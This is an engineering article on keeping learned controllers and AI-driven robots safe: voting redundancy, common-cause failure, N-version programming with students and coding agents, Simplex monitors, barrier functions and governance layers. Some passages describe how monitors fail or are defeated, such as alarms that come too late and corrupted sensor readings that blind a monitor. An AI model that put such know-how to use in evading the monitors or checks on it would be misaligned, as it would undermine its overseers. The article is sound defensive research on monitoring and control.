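The appeal of redundancy is that it seems to multiply small probabilities. In majority voting, three channels compute the same command and a voter passes on the value that at least two of them agree on. If each channel fails with probability p, independently of the others, the system fails with probability

3p² − 2p³

There are three pairs of channels, and both channels in a pair fail with probability p². Each p² includes the case in which all three channels fail, so the formula subtracts 2p³ to count that case only once. For p = 0.01, the result is about 0.0003, which is 34 times smaller than p.

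Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that disables all three at once, such as a flooded equipment bay or a bug in software they all run. This common-cause failure has a probability of 0.001, and voting gives no protection against it. The remaining failures, with a probability of 0.009 per channel, add about 0.00024. The system then fails with a probability of about 0.0012, four times the figure calculated by assuming independence, and the shared cause accounts for four-fifths of the total.

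| System, each channel fails with probability 0.01 | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Majority of three | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| Majority of five | 0.00001 | 0.0010 |

Adding two channels improves reliability thirtyfold if the channels fail independently, but barely changes it if they share failures. If a tenth of failures are shared, adding channels cannot make the system more than ten times as reliable as a single channel. Better components don't remove this limit.

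This is why the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, counts any set of failures as a single failure unless they can be shown to be independent. An authority check can easily make failures dependent. If three channels all wait for one policy engine and fail closed, an outage of that engine stops all three. Even if the engine failed only once in 10,000 hours, its failure rate would be 100,000 times the target, however reliable the channels are. Giving each channel its own copy of the engine would keep one outage from stopping all three, but a mistaken rule would still block the same command in every copy.

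Independent failure is a reasonable assumption for parts that wear out in separate boxes with separate power supplies. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that this does not follow for design faults. Software fails when an input triggers a mistake, not through wear, and the same input may trigger mistakes in several programs.

Butler and Finelli showed how much calculated reliability depends on assuming that programs fail independently. Three programs that run once a second and each fail on one run in a million would, if independent, fail together about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance that they fail together in a given hour could be anywhere between zero and one percent.

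Testing can't establish independence either. The system fails whenever two programs fail together, so each pair's rate of joint failure must be below the system's target failure rate, and measuring it takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli describe programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours, while two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and a tester who concluded that the programs were independent would expect one only about every 3 billion hours. Experiments can therefore refute independence in fairly unreliable programs but can't confirm it in very reliable ones.

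### A faulty channel that sends conflicting values

Majority voting also assumes that a faulty channel sends the same wrong value to every receiver. If a transmitter's voltage drifts to the borderline between a one and a zero, one receiver may read a one and another a zero. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease named this the Byzantine generals problem in 1982, after generals who have to agree on a plan by messenger even though some are traitors.

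Suppose channel A reads an angle from a sensor and sends it to channels B and C, and all healthy channels must act on the same value.

1. B receives 5 degrees from A. C reports to B that it received 9 degrees from A.
2. Either A sent different values or C is misreporting. B receives the same messages in both cases, so it can't tell which channel is faulty.
3. If C is faulty, B has to use 5, because A is healthy and uses 5. Since B can't distinguish the cases, it must use 5 in both.
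4. By the same reasoning, C must use 9. If A is the faulty one, two healthy channels now act on different angles.

A fourth channel, D, solves the problem. B, C and D send one another the values they received from A, and each uses the middle value. If A is faulty and sends them 5, 9 and 5, all three hold the same set of values and use 5. If C is faulty instead, B and D each hold at least two correct values, so the middle one is correct. In general, tolerating f faults of this kind takes 3f + 1 channels, and this method needs f + 1 rounds of messages.

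Digital signatures reduce the number of channels needed to tolerate a single fault from four to three. If A sends a signed 5 to B and a signed 9 to C, B and C can show each other what they received, and both then know that A is faulty. Message authentication codes with a shared key wouldn't help, since C could have computed the tag for 9 itself. Designers therefore have to choose between adding a fourth channel and using signatures that may take milliseconds to verify.

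The extra messages also take time. If a round takes 50 µs, two rounds take 100 µs, which is a tenth of a 1 kHz loop's period but longer than the 62.5 µs period of a motor's current loop. The number of rounds is fixed, so an engineer can include their delay in a timing analysis.

### Airbus, Boeing and the brake pedal

Some aircraft systems need only detect a fault, because the aircraft can fly safely without them. On the Airbus A310, two different programs on two different processors control the slats and flaps, which extend from the wing for take-off and landing. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports that the system disconnects if the two outputs differ by more than a set threshold for a set time, and that the crew can land without it.

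The A320's main flight controls have to keep working, so Airbus used several flight control computers, each with two halves. The command half drives the control surface, and the monitor half separately computes the same command. If the two disagree for too long, the computer disconnects itself, without needing to identify which half is wrong, and another takes over. Dominique Brière and Pascal Traverse, two engineers on the project, described the arrangement in 1993.

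Suppose each half fails once in 10,000 hours. The pair shuts down about once in 5,000 hours, which is poor. But if any one of three pairs can control the aircraft, and they fail independently, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is about 8 × 10⁻¹², well below the target. To make independence more plausible, Airbus used two types of computer from different manufacturers, with different processors. The command and monitor halves also run different software, so there are four programs instead of one.

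How long a disagreement must last before a computer is disconnected is a compromise, because too short a limit disconnects healthy computers over harmless differences between sensors, and too long a limit lets a faulty command move the surface. With a limit of 50 ms, the unstable plant with a = 5 would drift 28 percent further from its intended state even if the faulty computer commanded nothing, and a command in the wrong direction would make the drift worse.

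The Boeing 777 uses voting instead. According to Y. C. Yeh's 1996 account, each of its three primary flight computers contains three lanes, with processors from three manufacturers, nine in all. Each computer sends its proposed command to the others on its own data bus, and each selects the median of the three proposals. The median suits control commands better than a strict majority because healthy channels rarely produce exactly the same number. If two channels command 2.0 and 2.1 degrees and the third commands 25, the median is 2.1.

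All nine lanes run programs compiled from the same source code by three different compilers. A flaw in one processor design or compiler should therefore affect only one lane in each computer, but a mistake in the source code would affect all nine lanes. If the primary flight computers fail altogether, the electronics at the actuators can take the pilots' commands directly, with less automatic help.

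Electro-hydraulic car brakes often have an even simpler fallback. In normal driving, a valve separates the pedal from the wheel brakes while a controller sets the pressure. If the controller or its power supply fails, the valve returns to its resting position and the driver's foot pushes fluid to the brakes directly. The driver loses anti-lock control and some braking force but can still stop. Because this path has no software, it doesn't share software faults with the controller.

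All these systems need a way to choose which channel's command reaches the actuator. This is one of the few questions of authority that engineers routinely settle inside a fast loop. Taking the median of three numbers needs at most three comparisons. At a fixed point in each cycle, the voter reads the values that have arrived and leaves out any that are missing, so a dead channel can't delay the others. But the voter only compares commands. If a mistaken planner gives all three channels the same harmful target, their commands will agree and the vote won't detect the mistake.

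### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Airbus's use of different programs raises the question of how different their failures are. Knight and Leveson studied this question with 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The students all used the same specification but worked separately, each writing a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared every result with that of a reference program.

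The programs were individually reliable, with six never failing and the average program failing on 0.07 percent of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the data, puts the number expected under independence at 127. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level, and the excess was about 100 standard deviations.

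About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not when a computer rounds. Other students checked whether three points lie on a line and forgot one of the possible orders. Every common fault in the early analysis involved programs from both universities.

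Critics, chiefly the computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis and his former students, blamed the experiment's method. They argued that the programmers were students who followed no strict process, that 200 tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow real diversity. They also cited their own study, in which identical faults were rare.

Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The students had tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and the programs failed less often than those in the critics' studies that published failure rates. The task was small, but so was the critics'. The experiment's specification allowed for diversity by leaving the choice of algorithms open, while the critics' 64-page specification had prescribed them. Counting identical faults does not test independence, because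 different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to the critics', had also rejected the hypothesis of independent failure.

The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence. It can't settle whether professional programmers would fail together as often, although the student with the most professional experience shared failures with one who had none. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they tested, and they didn't claim that using different versions is useless. In their data, groups of three programs with majority voting failed on about 0.004 percent of inputs, nearly twenty times less often than single programs. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the groups would have failed more than six hundred times less often than single programs.

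Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. On a million inputs, 27 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the shared failures came from one geometrical error, in which the program drew a circle through three points instead of finding the smallest circle that contains them. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs by different agents.

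Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. Without that program, the average for single programs falls to about 173. Voting removed unusual failures much better than shared ones, and 32 percent of the groups still failed on some inputs. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed. A designer might have gained more by choosing one good program than by combining three average ones, though good programs would have been hard to identify without a trusted reference program.

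### Networks that share their training

The same problem is more severe for learned controllers. Three copies of a neural network with the same weights compute the same output from the same input. Voting among them protects against a damaged memory chip in one channel but not against a flaw from training. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent problem in digital nuclear controls, where the main common-cause concern is a fault shared by every identical copy and the established defence is to use different designs.

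Training the three networks separately helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If none of them was trained on examples of ice, all three may brake too hard on it, even if they started from different random weights. Their agreement would then make the command look more trustworthy than it is.

In 2025, Elliot Kim and three colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The models were answering written questions, so the 60 percent figure doesn't carry over to motor or brake controllers, for which comparable measurements seem to be scarce. But it is a reason not to assume that using different developers guarantees different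 mistakes. An engineer could measure the overlap for a particular set of controllers by running them through the same simulated scenarios, although rare joint failures would raise the same problem of test length.

Making the networks more different also makes voting harder, because a voter needs similar outputs to compare. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead. One network steers left, another steers right, and a third brakes without steering. Each response might be safe, but the median steering command is straight on, and if the voter also takes the median brake command, it selects no braking. A wider threshold for disagreement doesn't solve this, since it also lets larger errors pass. Conventional flight software has a milder version of the problem. Knight and Leveson's reply quotes a report in which the critics themselves ruled out different algorithms for flight control computers, partly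 because matching results were hard to guarantee.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which the channels use different algorithms or sensors and don't have to do the same work. For example, a trained network might recognise obstacles from camera images while a simple geometric program checks laser measurements for anything in the way. The geometric program can't tell whether an object is a pedestrian, but it doesn't share the network's training data, and engineers can prove the conditions under which it detects an object. It can override the network when the two disagree about whether the path is clear, without having to produce the same steering command. Both still depend on the car's power supply and brakes, so the designer also has to analyse those for common causes of failure.

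## Simulation and physical tests: monitors that limit a learned controller within the deadline

When engineers can't prove that a learned controller is safe, they can still limit what it does to the machine. In runtime assurance, a monitor compares measurements with limits that engineers worked out beforehand to detect a defined unsafe condition. When that condition appears, a simpler fallback controller takes over. The comparison can take only a few microseconds, so it fits into loops that have no time for an authority check.

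### Switching while recovery is still possible

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new control software on a running machine. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally commands the plant. A fallback controller does the same job less well but is simple enough to verify. In each cycle, a monitor selects which controller's command reaches the actuator.

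The monitor has to switch to the fallback controller while that controller can still succeed. A state is recoverable if the fallback controller can bring the plant from that state to a safe condition without breaking a safety limit. The recoverable set contains all such states. It depends on the fallback controller and the actuators as well as the plant, so a car 30 m from a wall at 20 m/s may be recoverable with good brakes but not with worn ones.

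The monitor checks one step ahead, because a command sent while the plant is in the recoverable set could push it out before the monitor runs again. It passes the advanced controller's command only if the plant will still be in the recoverable set when the fallback controller could next take over. If the plant starts inside the set, this rule keeps it there, however bad the advanced controller is. The guarantee depends on the plant model, the measurements and the offline proof of the fallback controller.

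Switching back to the learned controller needs a rule too, because rapid switching between two stable controllers can make a plant unstable. Designers either have the system wait until the plant is well inside the recoverable set or keep the fallback controller active for a minimum period, called the dwell time.

### What a slow monitor costs

Suppose the fallback controller of a car can only brake, at 8 m/s². From 20 m/s, stopping takes 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 m. The car also travels some distance between the measurement and the moment the brakes act, so the monitor must trigger at a distance of

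v × t + v² ÷ (2b)

where v is the speed, t is the reaction time and b is the braking rate. A reaction time of 10 ms adds 0.2 m, and one of 1 s adds 20 m. A slower monitor has to interrupt the learned controller earlier, or the car has to drive more slowly.

| Reaction time | Trigger distance at 20 m/s | Highest safe speed 25.2 m from an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 25.2 m | 20.0 m/s |
| 100 ms | 27 m | 19.3 m/s |
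| 600 ms | 37 m | 15.8 m/s |
| 1 s | 45 m | 13.6 m/s |

The 600 ms row matches the average response time of the StepGuard guard model. A car could wait that long for the model's verdict by driving about a fifth slower, but only if 600 ms were a guaranteed maximum.

These distances assume that the car holds its speed during the reaction time, but a faulty learned controller might accelerate. At 3 m/s², one second of acceleration takes the car to 23 m/s, and the trigger distance grows from 45 to almost 55 m. With a reaction time of 10 ms, the same fault adds less than 0.1 m.

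A monitor can also run in parallel with the controller, so that commands go out without waiting for it. The loop keeps its period and its delay margin, but the monitor's computing time still counts towards t. If the monitor takes 30 ms to compute, a car at 20 m/s travels another 0.6 m before the monitor can react.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested the design on two physical machines in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. The first was a pendulum that a motor keeps upright by swinging the horizontal arm below it. A network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation, normally balanced the pendulum. The network ran under Linux, while the monitor and the fallback controller ran under a real-time operating system on the same chip. A hypervisor, software that divides a computer into isolated parts, kept the two sides separate, and only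 the real-time side could command the motor.

Nesti and colleagues approximated the recoverable set with an ellipsoid. The monitor combines the pendulum's two angles and two speeds into an index, which is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. If the index reaches 1, the fallback controller takes over, and the network regains control once the index falls below 0.1. The control loop ran every 4 ms and the monitor every 2 ms. In 10,000 measurements, computing the index took at most 0.38 µs and choosing the controller at most 3.1 µs.

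The network was much slower. Sending it the pendulum's state and getting a command back took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms, and the slowest reply arrived 24 µs before the end of the period. These measurements don't prove a worst case, and by the 3/n rule a late reply could still occur as often as every 13 seconds. The monitor therefore also checks whether the network has delivered a fresh command, so the fallback controller can take over when the network is late as well as when it is wrong.

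In a demonstration, someone pushed the pendulum, the network's response drove it towards instability, and the fallback controller brought it back. Nesti and colleagues left out the one-step prediction because time was tight and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set. They never saw the pendulum leave the true set in a single step. They also sampled the ellipsoid's edge in simulation while varying the model's parameters by 5 percent, and found no unrecoverable states. They acknowledge that such sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

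The second machine was a four-wheeled rover that a learned controller drove along a corridor. A monitor measured distances with a laser scanner and used three zones around the rover. The monitor limited the speed to 1.5 m/s if an obstacle was in the outer zone and to 1 m/s if one was in the middle zone, and it stopped the rover if one was in the inner zone. The loop ran every 100 ms, the time the scanner needed for a new measurement.

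When Nesti and colleagues threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, it began to stop within one period. In another test, they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The monitor limited the speed near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without a collision. They also checked that the rover stopped in time when it drove straight at a wall at almost 3 m/s. They did not set the side zones for that speed, because the rover would then have stopped constantly in a corridor 2 m wide.

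After the rover stops in the inner zone, a person has to approve before the network can drive again. This authority check does no harm because the rover is standing still and can wait.

### A robot that must stay near its path

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues applied the same method to a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of a planned path. They estimated the recoverable set with about 1.2 million short simulations of the fallback controller, which drives at no more than 0.5 m/s towards a point ahead on the path. From the starting states they accepted as recoverable, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 m from the path.

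The monitor's trigger is set further inward so that the monitor doesn't have to predict the next state in every cycle. The robot's top speed is 1 m/s, so it covers at most 0.05 m in one control period, and the monitor therefore triggers at 0.631 m instead of 0.681 m. It also triggers when the robot's angle to the path is too large. After either trigger, the fallback controller runs for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest time it needed to settle in the simulations.

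They then ran 480 simulations of eight controllers on two tracks, including a network whose training they had cut short so that it would drive badly. These are the results on the track with sharp corners:

| Controller | Largest distance from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback controller alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Trained network alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Trained network with monitor | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
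| Badly trained network alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Badly trained network with monitor | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |

The monitor kept even the badly trained network within the 1 m safety limit, but only because the designers had left room for error. The robot strayed to 0.936 m, well beyond the 0.681 m the analysis had predicted, because the random paths in the analysis didn't include such sharp corners.

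The monitor also slowed the trained network until it was hardly faster than the fallback controller alone. On the gently curved track, though, the network kept its full speed because the monitor rarely needed to intervene. Jäger and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the cautious estimate of the recoverable set and the long dwell time. A better fallback controller would enlarge the set, so improving the fallback may increase performance more than improving the network.

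They also ran the badly trained network with its monitor on a real robot, but published only a recording and no measurements.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A control barrier function limits a learned controller without switching it off. The designer chooses a function h of the plant's state that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. A filter between the controller and the actuator then enforces

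h′ ≥ −αh

where h′ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The plant may approach the boundary, but ever more slowly as it gets closer. If the requested command satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. If not, the filter substitutes the closest command that does.

Take a robot that drives straight towards a wall, and let h be its distance d from the wall. If v is its speed, the distance changes at a rate of −v, and the condition becomes

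v ≤ αd

With α = 1 per second and the wall 2 m away, the speed limit is 2 m/s. A request for 1.5 m/s passes unchanged, while a request for 3 m/s or 30 m/s becomes 2 m/s. At 1 m the limit is 1 m/s. If the robot starts 2 m away and the requested speed always exceeds the limit, the robot is 0.74 m from the wall after one second and 0.27 m after two, and in the model it never touches the wall.

The filter has to run often for this to work. If it runs every 10 ms, the robot covers at most 1 percent of the remaining distance before the next update. If it runs once a second, the robot holds 2 m/s for the whole second and reaches the wall just as the next command is due.

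The example also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² needs the entire 2 m to stop from 2 m/s. Its barrier function must include the braking distance, for instance h = d − v² ÷ (2b). Then h is positive exactly when the robot can still stop in time, so the function describes the same recoverable set as the braking example.

This method usually interferes less than switching, because the learned controller keeps as much of its command as the limit allows. The rover's zones are a coarse version of it, with three fixed steps instead of a smooth limit. The filter needs a model of how each command changes h. With several limits, it typically solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle, and engineers must bound the time this takes. The limits can also conflict. If one obstacle requires the car to steer left and another requires it to steer right,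 there may be no permitted command, so the designer still needs a fallback.

### A safety program that uses the network's output

A monitor that has little information about its surroundings must be conservative. In the Synergistic Simplex design, a simple laser-based program can override the driving network. The program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle only if the obstacle is tall enough for its distance, and this sets a maximum safe speed. The program also has no lane information, so it brakes for cars parked in the next lane.

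Bansal and colleagues solved this by giving the program the lane boundaries that the network detects. Safety engineers normally avoid using unverified outputs this way, but Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee against missed obstacles still holds if lane detection and the network's obstacle detection are independent, meaning neither feeds the other. The program must not take input from an earlier processing stage that feeds the network's obstacle detection, because one fault there could cause errors in both the network and the program meant to catch its mistakes.

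The design was tested in 60 simulated drives in which the network failed to notice an obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed in all ten runs with the network alone. The laser-based program prevented every crash, with or without lane information. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car finished its route in one of ten runs without lane information and seven of ten with it.

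After ten runs without a crash, the crash rate could still be as high as one in four, so the main evidence for safety is the proof. The proof holds only if obstacles do not move towards the car, the sensors work, and lane detection is correct. If lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, the new design protects the car less well than the old one, since a misplaced lane boundary can make an obstacle straight ahead seem harmless. In the simulations, the laser delivered new data only twice a second, and a car at 20 m/s travels 10 m between updates.

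In a separate simulation, the program sent the missed obstacle's location to a conventional planner instead of braking at once. The car then completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. This worked only when the planner began a lane change before the car entered the braking zone.

### Robots that plan several movements at once

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models are too slow to run in every control cycle, so each run produces a batch of movements, which the robot carries out before running the model again. If a cup slips halfway through a batch, the robot keeps moving as if it still held the cup.

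*VLA-Corrector* (Pan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) adds a monitor that runs while the robot carries out a batch of movements. A small network predicts how the camera's view should change after each movement, and the monitor compares this prediction with what the camera records. If the two disagree for several steps in a row, the robot discards the remaining movements and the model plans again, with a correction that steers it back towards the expected course.

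In 5,000 simulated trials per method, the monitor raised the success rate from 65.4 to 73.1 percent and the average computing time per step from 8.1 to 10.0 ms. Planning every 30 movements instead of every 50 took about as much computing time per step as using the monitor, but reached only 69.4 percent. About half of the monitor's improvement therefore came from the extra computing time and the rest from using it at the right moment. On a real robot arm, success rose from 56 to 73 percent over 180 trials per method. The largest gain, from 40 to 68 percent, came when someone moved an object during the task.

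This monitor makes the robot better at its task, but it doesn't provide runtime assurance, because there is no verified fallback controller. After an alarm, the same model that caused the problem plans the next movements. More than a quarter of the trials on the real arm still failed. The monitor also waits for several bad steps before it acts, which prevents false alarms from brief glitches but adds to the reaction time.

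### Alarms that come too late

Developers usually judge a monitor by how well it distinguishes failed runs from successful ones. A monitor that does this well is still useless if its alarm comes too late for the robot to recover. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how often alarms come too late. They recorded 1,562 simulated runs of two vision-language-action models, and 262 of the runs failed. They then restarted the simulation more than 128,000 times from thousands of saved moments to find the last moment from which the robot could still succeed.

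In the main setting for one model, only 14 of 66 failed runs contained a moment from which the estimated chance of success was at least a half if the robot could only carry on. In those 14 runs, the last such moment typically came at step 44 of 220. A simple monitor that detected when the arm stopped making progress raised its alarm at step 133 on average.

Across the settings, if carrying on was the only option, every real monitor raised its alarm too late in more than half of the runs where lateness could be measured. This overstates the monitors' weakness. The chance to recover passes so quickly that, for one of the two models, alarms at random times would also have come too late in about 73 percent of recoverable failures.

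Improving the robot's response to an alarm helped more than improving the alarm itself might have. When the robot could also pause, release the object if necessary, pull back and try again, 34 of the 66 failures were recoverable, up from 14. The same manoeuvre made fewer failures recoverable in some other settings, so a fallback needs testing in the conditions where it will run.

False alarms were the other problem. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assumed that stopping and resetting the robot takes ten times as long as a typical successful run. Of 1,000 attempts in the main setting, about 137 fail. A perfect detector that stopped each of these at once would save about as much time as 31 resets take. Each false alarm wastes about 1.2 resets' worth of time, including the repeated attempt, so the detector would break even at about 25 false alarms in 863 good runs, or 3 percent. The monitor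 that watched for lack of progress would break even at only 1 percent, because it stopped failures late. Its actual rate was 7 percent, so using no monitor would have taken less time. None of the monitors clearly saved time in the two main settings, although one did in some tests with a deliberately weakened model that failed more often.

That calculation doesn't carry over to brakes or aircraft, because every failure in the simulations was a robot that ran out of time, which does little harm. If a failure means a collision, a designer will accept many more false alarms to prevent one. The result about lateness is more general. These monitors detect signs that something is already going wrong, whereas a Simplex monitor works backwards from the recoverable set to the latest safe moment to switch. Working that out is feasible for a pendulum with four state variables, but much harder for an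 arm that handles loose objects and relies on a camera.

### Barriers that are themselves learned

For complicated plants, engineers may train a network to compute the barrier. In one common form, called a barrier certificate, the network gives every state a value B, which must be at least 1 in unsafe states and must not rise on average as the plant moves. If both conditions hold everywhere, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of B. But training covers only some states, and the plant may change after delivery.

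*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor for the certificate itself. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1 and is multiplied after each step by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in B and λ is a weight chosen before the step. It raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. If the certificate is valid, the score doesn't grow on average, and the probability of a false alarm is at most 5 percent per run.

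Collecting this evidence takes time. Suppose B starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.05 each step. With a stake of 2, the score grows by 10 percent a step and reaches 20 after 32 steps, but B reaches 1 after only 18 steps. With a stake of 10, the alarm comes after 8 steps, while B is still 0.5. With that stake, though, a single drop of 0.1 in B would set the score to zero for the rest of the run. Cao and colleagues adjust the stake automatically. They state that an alarm means the certificate has lost support and does not imply imminent danger. The guarantee limits false alarms but does not limit missed ones.

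A 5 percent limit allows up to 50 false alarms in 1,000 runs with a valid certificate. This is acceptable if the response is to slow down briefly, but not if it is to stop on a motorway. In a test with a vision-language-action model, the monitor and a predefined response reduced the number of unsafe runs. Computing the barrier and the score took 0.43 ms per step on average, which is negligible for a loop that runs every 100 ms but nearly half the period of a 1 kHz loop.

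### False measurements

The switching rule works only if the monitor has accurate information about the plant's state. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) shows that an attacker who corrupts enough measurements can make a safe and an unsafe situation look the same to any monitor that relies on those measurements.

Suppose a car at 20 m/s has two distance sensors. One reports an obstacle at 24 m and the other reports a clear road for 60 m. The monitor should brake if the first is correct and not if the second is, but the two readings alone don't show which sensor is wrong. If the monitor always uses the shorter distance, an attacker who corrupts one sensor can't make it miss an obstacle but can stop the car at any time. A third sensor would let the monitor use the median, which tolerates one corrupted reading.

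An attacker may not need to falsify anything. The rover in the corridor stopped correctly for a cardboard box, so anyone with a box could stop it, and it would then stay stopped until a person restarted it. If the fallback is a full stop, the designer has to consider where the machine might stop.

### Learned controllers in flight

Learned controllers have also flown full-size aircraft. In December 2022, they first flew the X-62A, an F-16 fighter rebuilt for research, and in September 2023 they flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA, the US military's research agency, reported 21 test flights in that period. Safety pilots on board could switch off the learned controller, but according to DARPA they never had to during the dogfights. In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab made three flights in which a learned agent from the company Helsing directed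 a Gripen E fighter in simulated long-range combat, also with a safety pilot on board.

These flights show that learned controllers can work outside a simulator, with real sensors and real delays. They are much weaker evidence of reliability. Even if the pilot did not need to intervene in any of 21 flights, the true intervention rate could be as high as about one in seven. A flight without pilot intervention also does not show how much of the success was due to the controller and how much to the automatic limits around it, unless the testers report how often those limits took effect.

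The fallback in these tests relied partly on a human pilot. An F-16 is unstable without its flight computers, so a pilot can take over only because conventional software keeps stabilising the aircraft. If a learned controller replaced that software in the innermost control loop, the fallback would have to be automatic.

### What simulation leaves untested

Most of the evidence on monitors comes from simulation, which leaves out some of the conditions that most affect whether a command meets its deadline. Many simulators stop their clock while the controller computes, so a command that takes 600 ms arrives on time in the test, whether or not it would in a real machine. Simulated computers also rarely share memory with other programs or slow down when they overheat.

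Friction is another weak point. Nesti and colleagues had to find the rover's speed limits by experiment, because its wheels slid on the corridor floor. When they doubled the network's speed, the rover also began to weave, probably because the network had never driven that fast in training. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues say that their simulations may not capture effects such as damage, delays and the behaviour of objects in contact.

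A simulation can also contain the same errors as the monitor. If engineers use one tyre model both to compute the recoverable set and to test the result, the monitor will pass even if the model overestimates grip. Bansal and colleagues tested in clear daylight on good roads without other traffic, and assumed that all sensors worked. Rain could reduce braking and degrade the laser measurements at the same time, so the car would need more distance to stop while the monitor was less able to measure the distance available.

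Tests on physical machines include these effects, but engineers can't safely repeat dangerous tests thousands of times. Nesti and colleagues plan to combine simulation with physical testing by driving a real vehicle while its computer receives sensor data from a simulated world. The tyres, brakes and computing delays would be real and the pedestrians simulated, but the camera images would be simulated too.

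## Prototype designs: governance placed above or beside the loop

A monitor or barrier function can keep a controller within safe limits, but it doesn't check whether anyone authorised the task. A robot arm moving at a safe speed can still deliver a parcel to the wrong person. Several prototypes add a check on authority without slowing the fast control loops. Some place it above the loops, where decisions come seconds apart, and others place it beside them, where it can withdraw permission while the loops keep running. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from simulation.

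### A governance layer above a robot's skills

In Qin and colleagues' framework, every packaged skill comes with a list of the permissions it needs, its risk level, the settings in which it may run and how to undo it. The governance layer first checks whether the robot may use the skill in its current setting. It then compares the details of the request, such as force and speed, with written rules, and can lower the speed instead of refusing it. While the skill runs, a monitor checks for violations and can pause the robot, stop it, return it to an earlier safe state or hand control to a person.

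Each of the 1,000 simulated trials used one of six skills in one of four settings, which ranged from a permissive simulation to a workspace shared with people. Half the trials contained an unauthorised request. In the other half, something went wrong after the skill started, such as excessive force or a person coming too close.

The framework intercepted 96.2 percent of unauthorised actions and blocked no legitimate ones. Simpler rules that failed to detect forbidden zones and missing human approvals intercepted 59.5 percent. But two earlier designs that Qin and colleagues rebuilt, AutoRT and RoboGuard, also intercepted 96.2 percent. The new framework did better only after a skill had started. The earlier designs don't monitor execution, so the robot carried on after every violation. With the new framework, it carried on after 22.2 percent of them.

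The improvement depends heavily on the probability that the simulated monitor detects each violation, which Qin and colleagues preset to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 depending on the setting. These values average 0.6, and the monitor detected 61.3 percent of violations. When they raised the probability to 1 in every setting, it detected 96.4 percent and unsafe continuation fell to zero. They chose lower values because a more sensitive monitor would raise more false alarms, but the published results give no false-alarm rate for it. The trials show what a monitor with a given detection rate would achieve, but they don't test whether anyone can build one.

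Detection was worst for people who came too close to the robot, at 24.8 percent, because the monitor checked for them only in the shared workspace. No requests were wrongly blocked, partly because the simulation had a sharp line between permitted and forbidden. Qin and colleagues expect some wrong refusals in practice.

The rule checks themselves took less than a microsecond. On a real robot, Qin and colleagues expect each call through the ROS 2 robot software to add 100 to 500 µs, longer than the 62.5 µs period of a motor's current loop. For servo loops faster than a millisecond and for reflexes that avoid collisions, they recommend leaving safety to barrier functions in the controller or to hardware interlocks, which are circuits that block a movement when, for example, a guard door is open.

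### Limits that expire

Advance authorisation lets a slow supervisor govern a fast control loop. The supervisor approves an operating envelope for the next fraction of a second and stores it beside the loop, which then only has to compare its commands with the stored limits. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, describes such a grant as a lease that lets a skill issue commands until a deadline on the robot's own clock.

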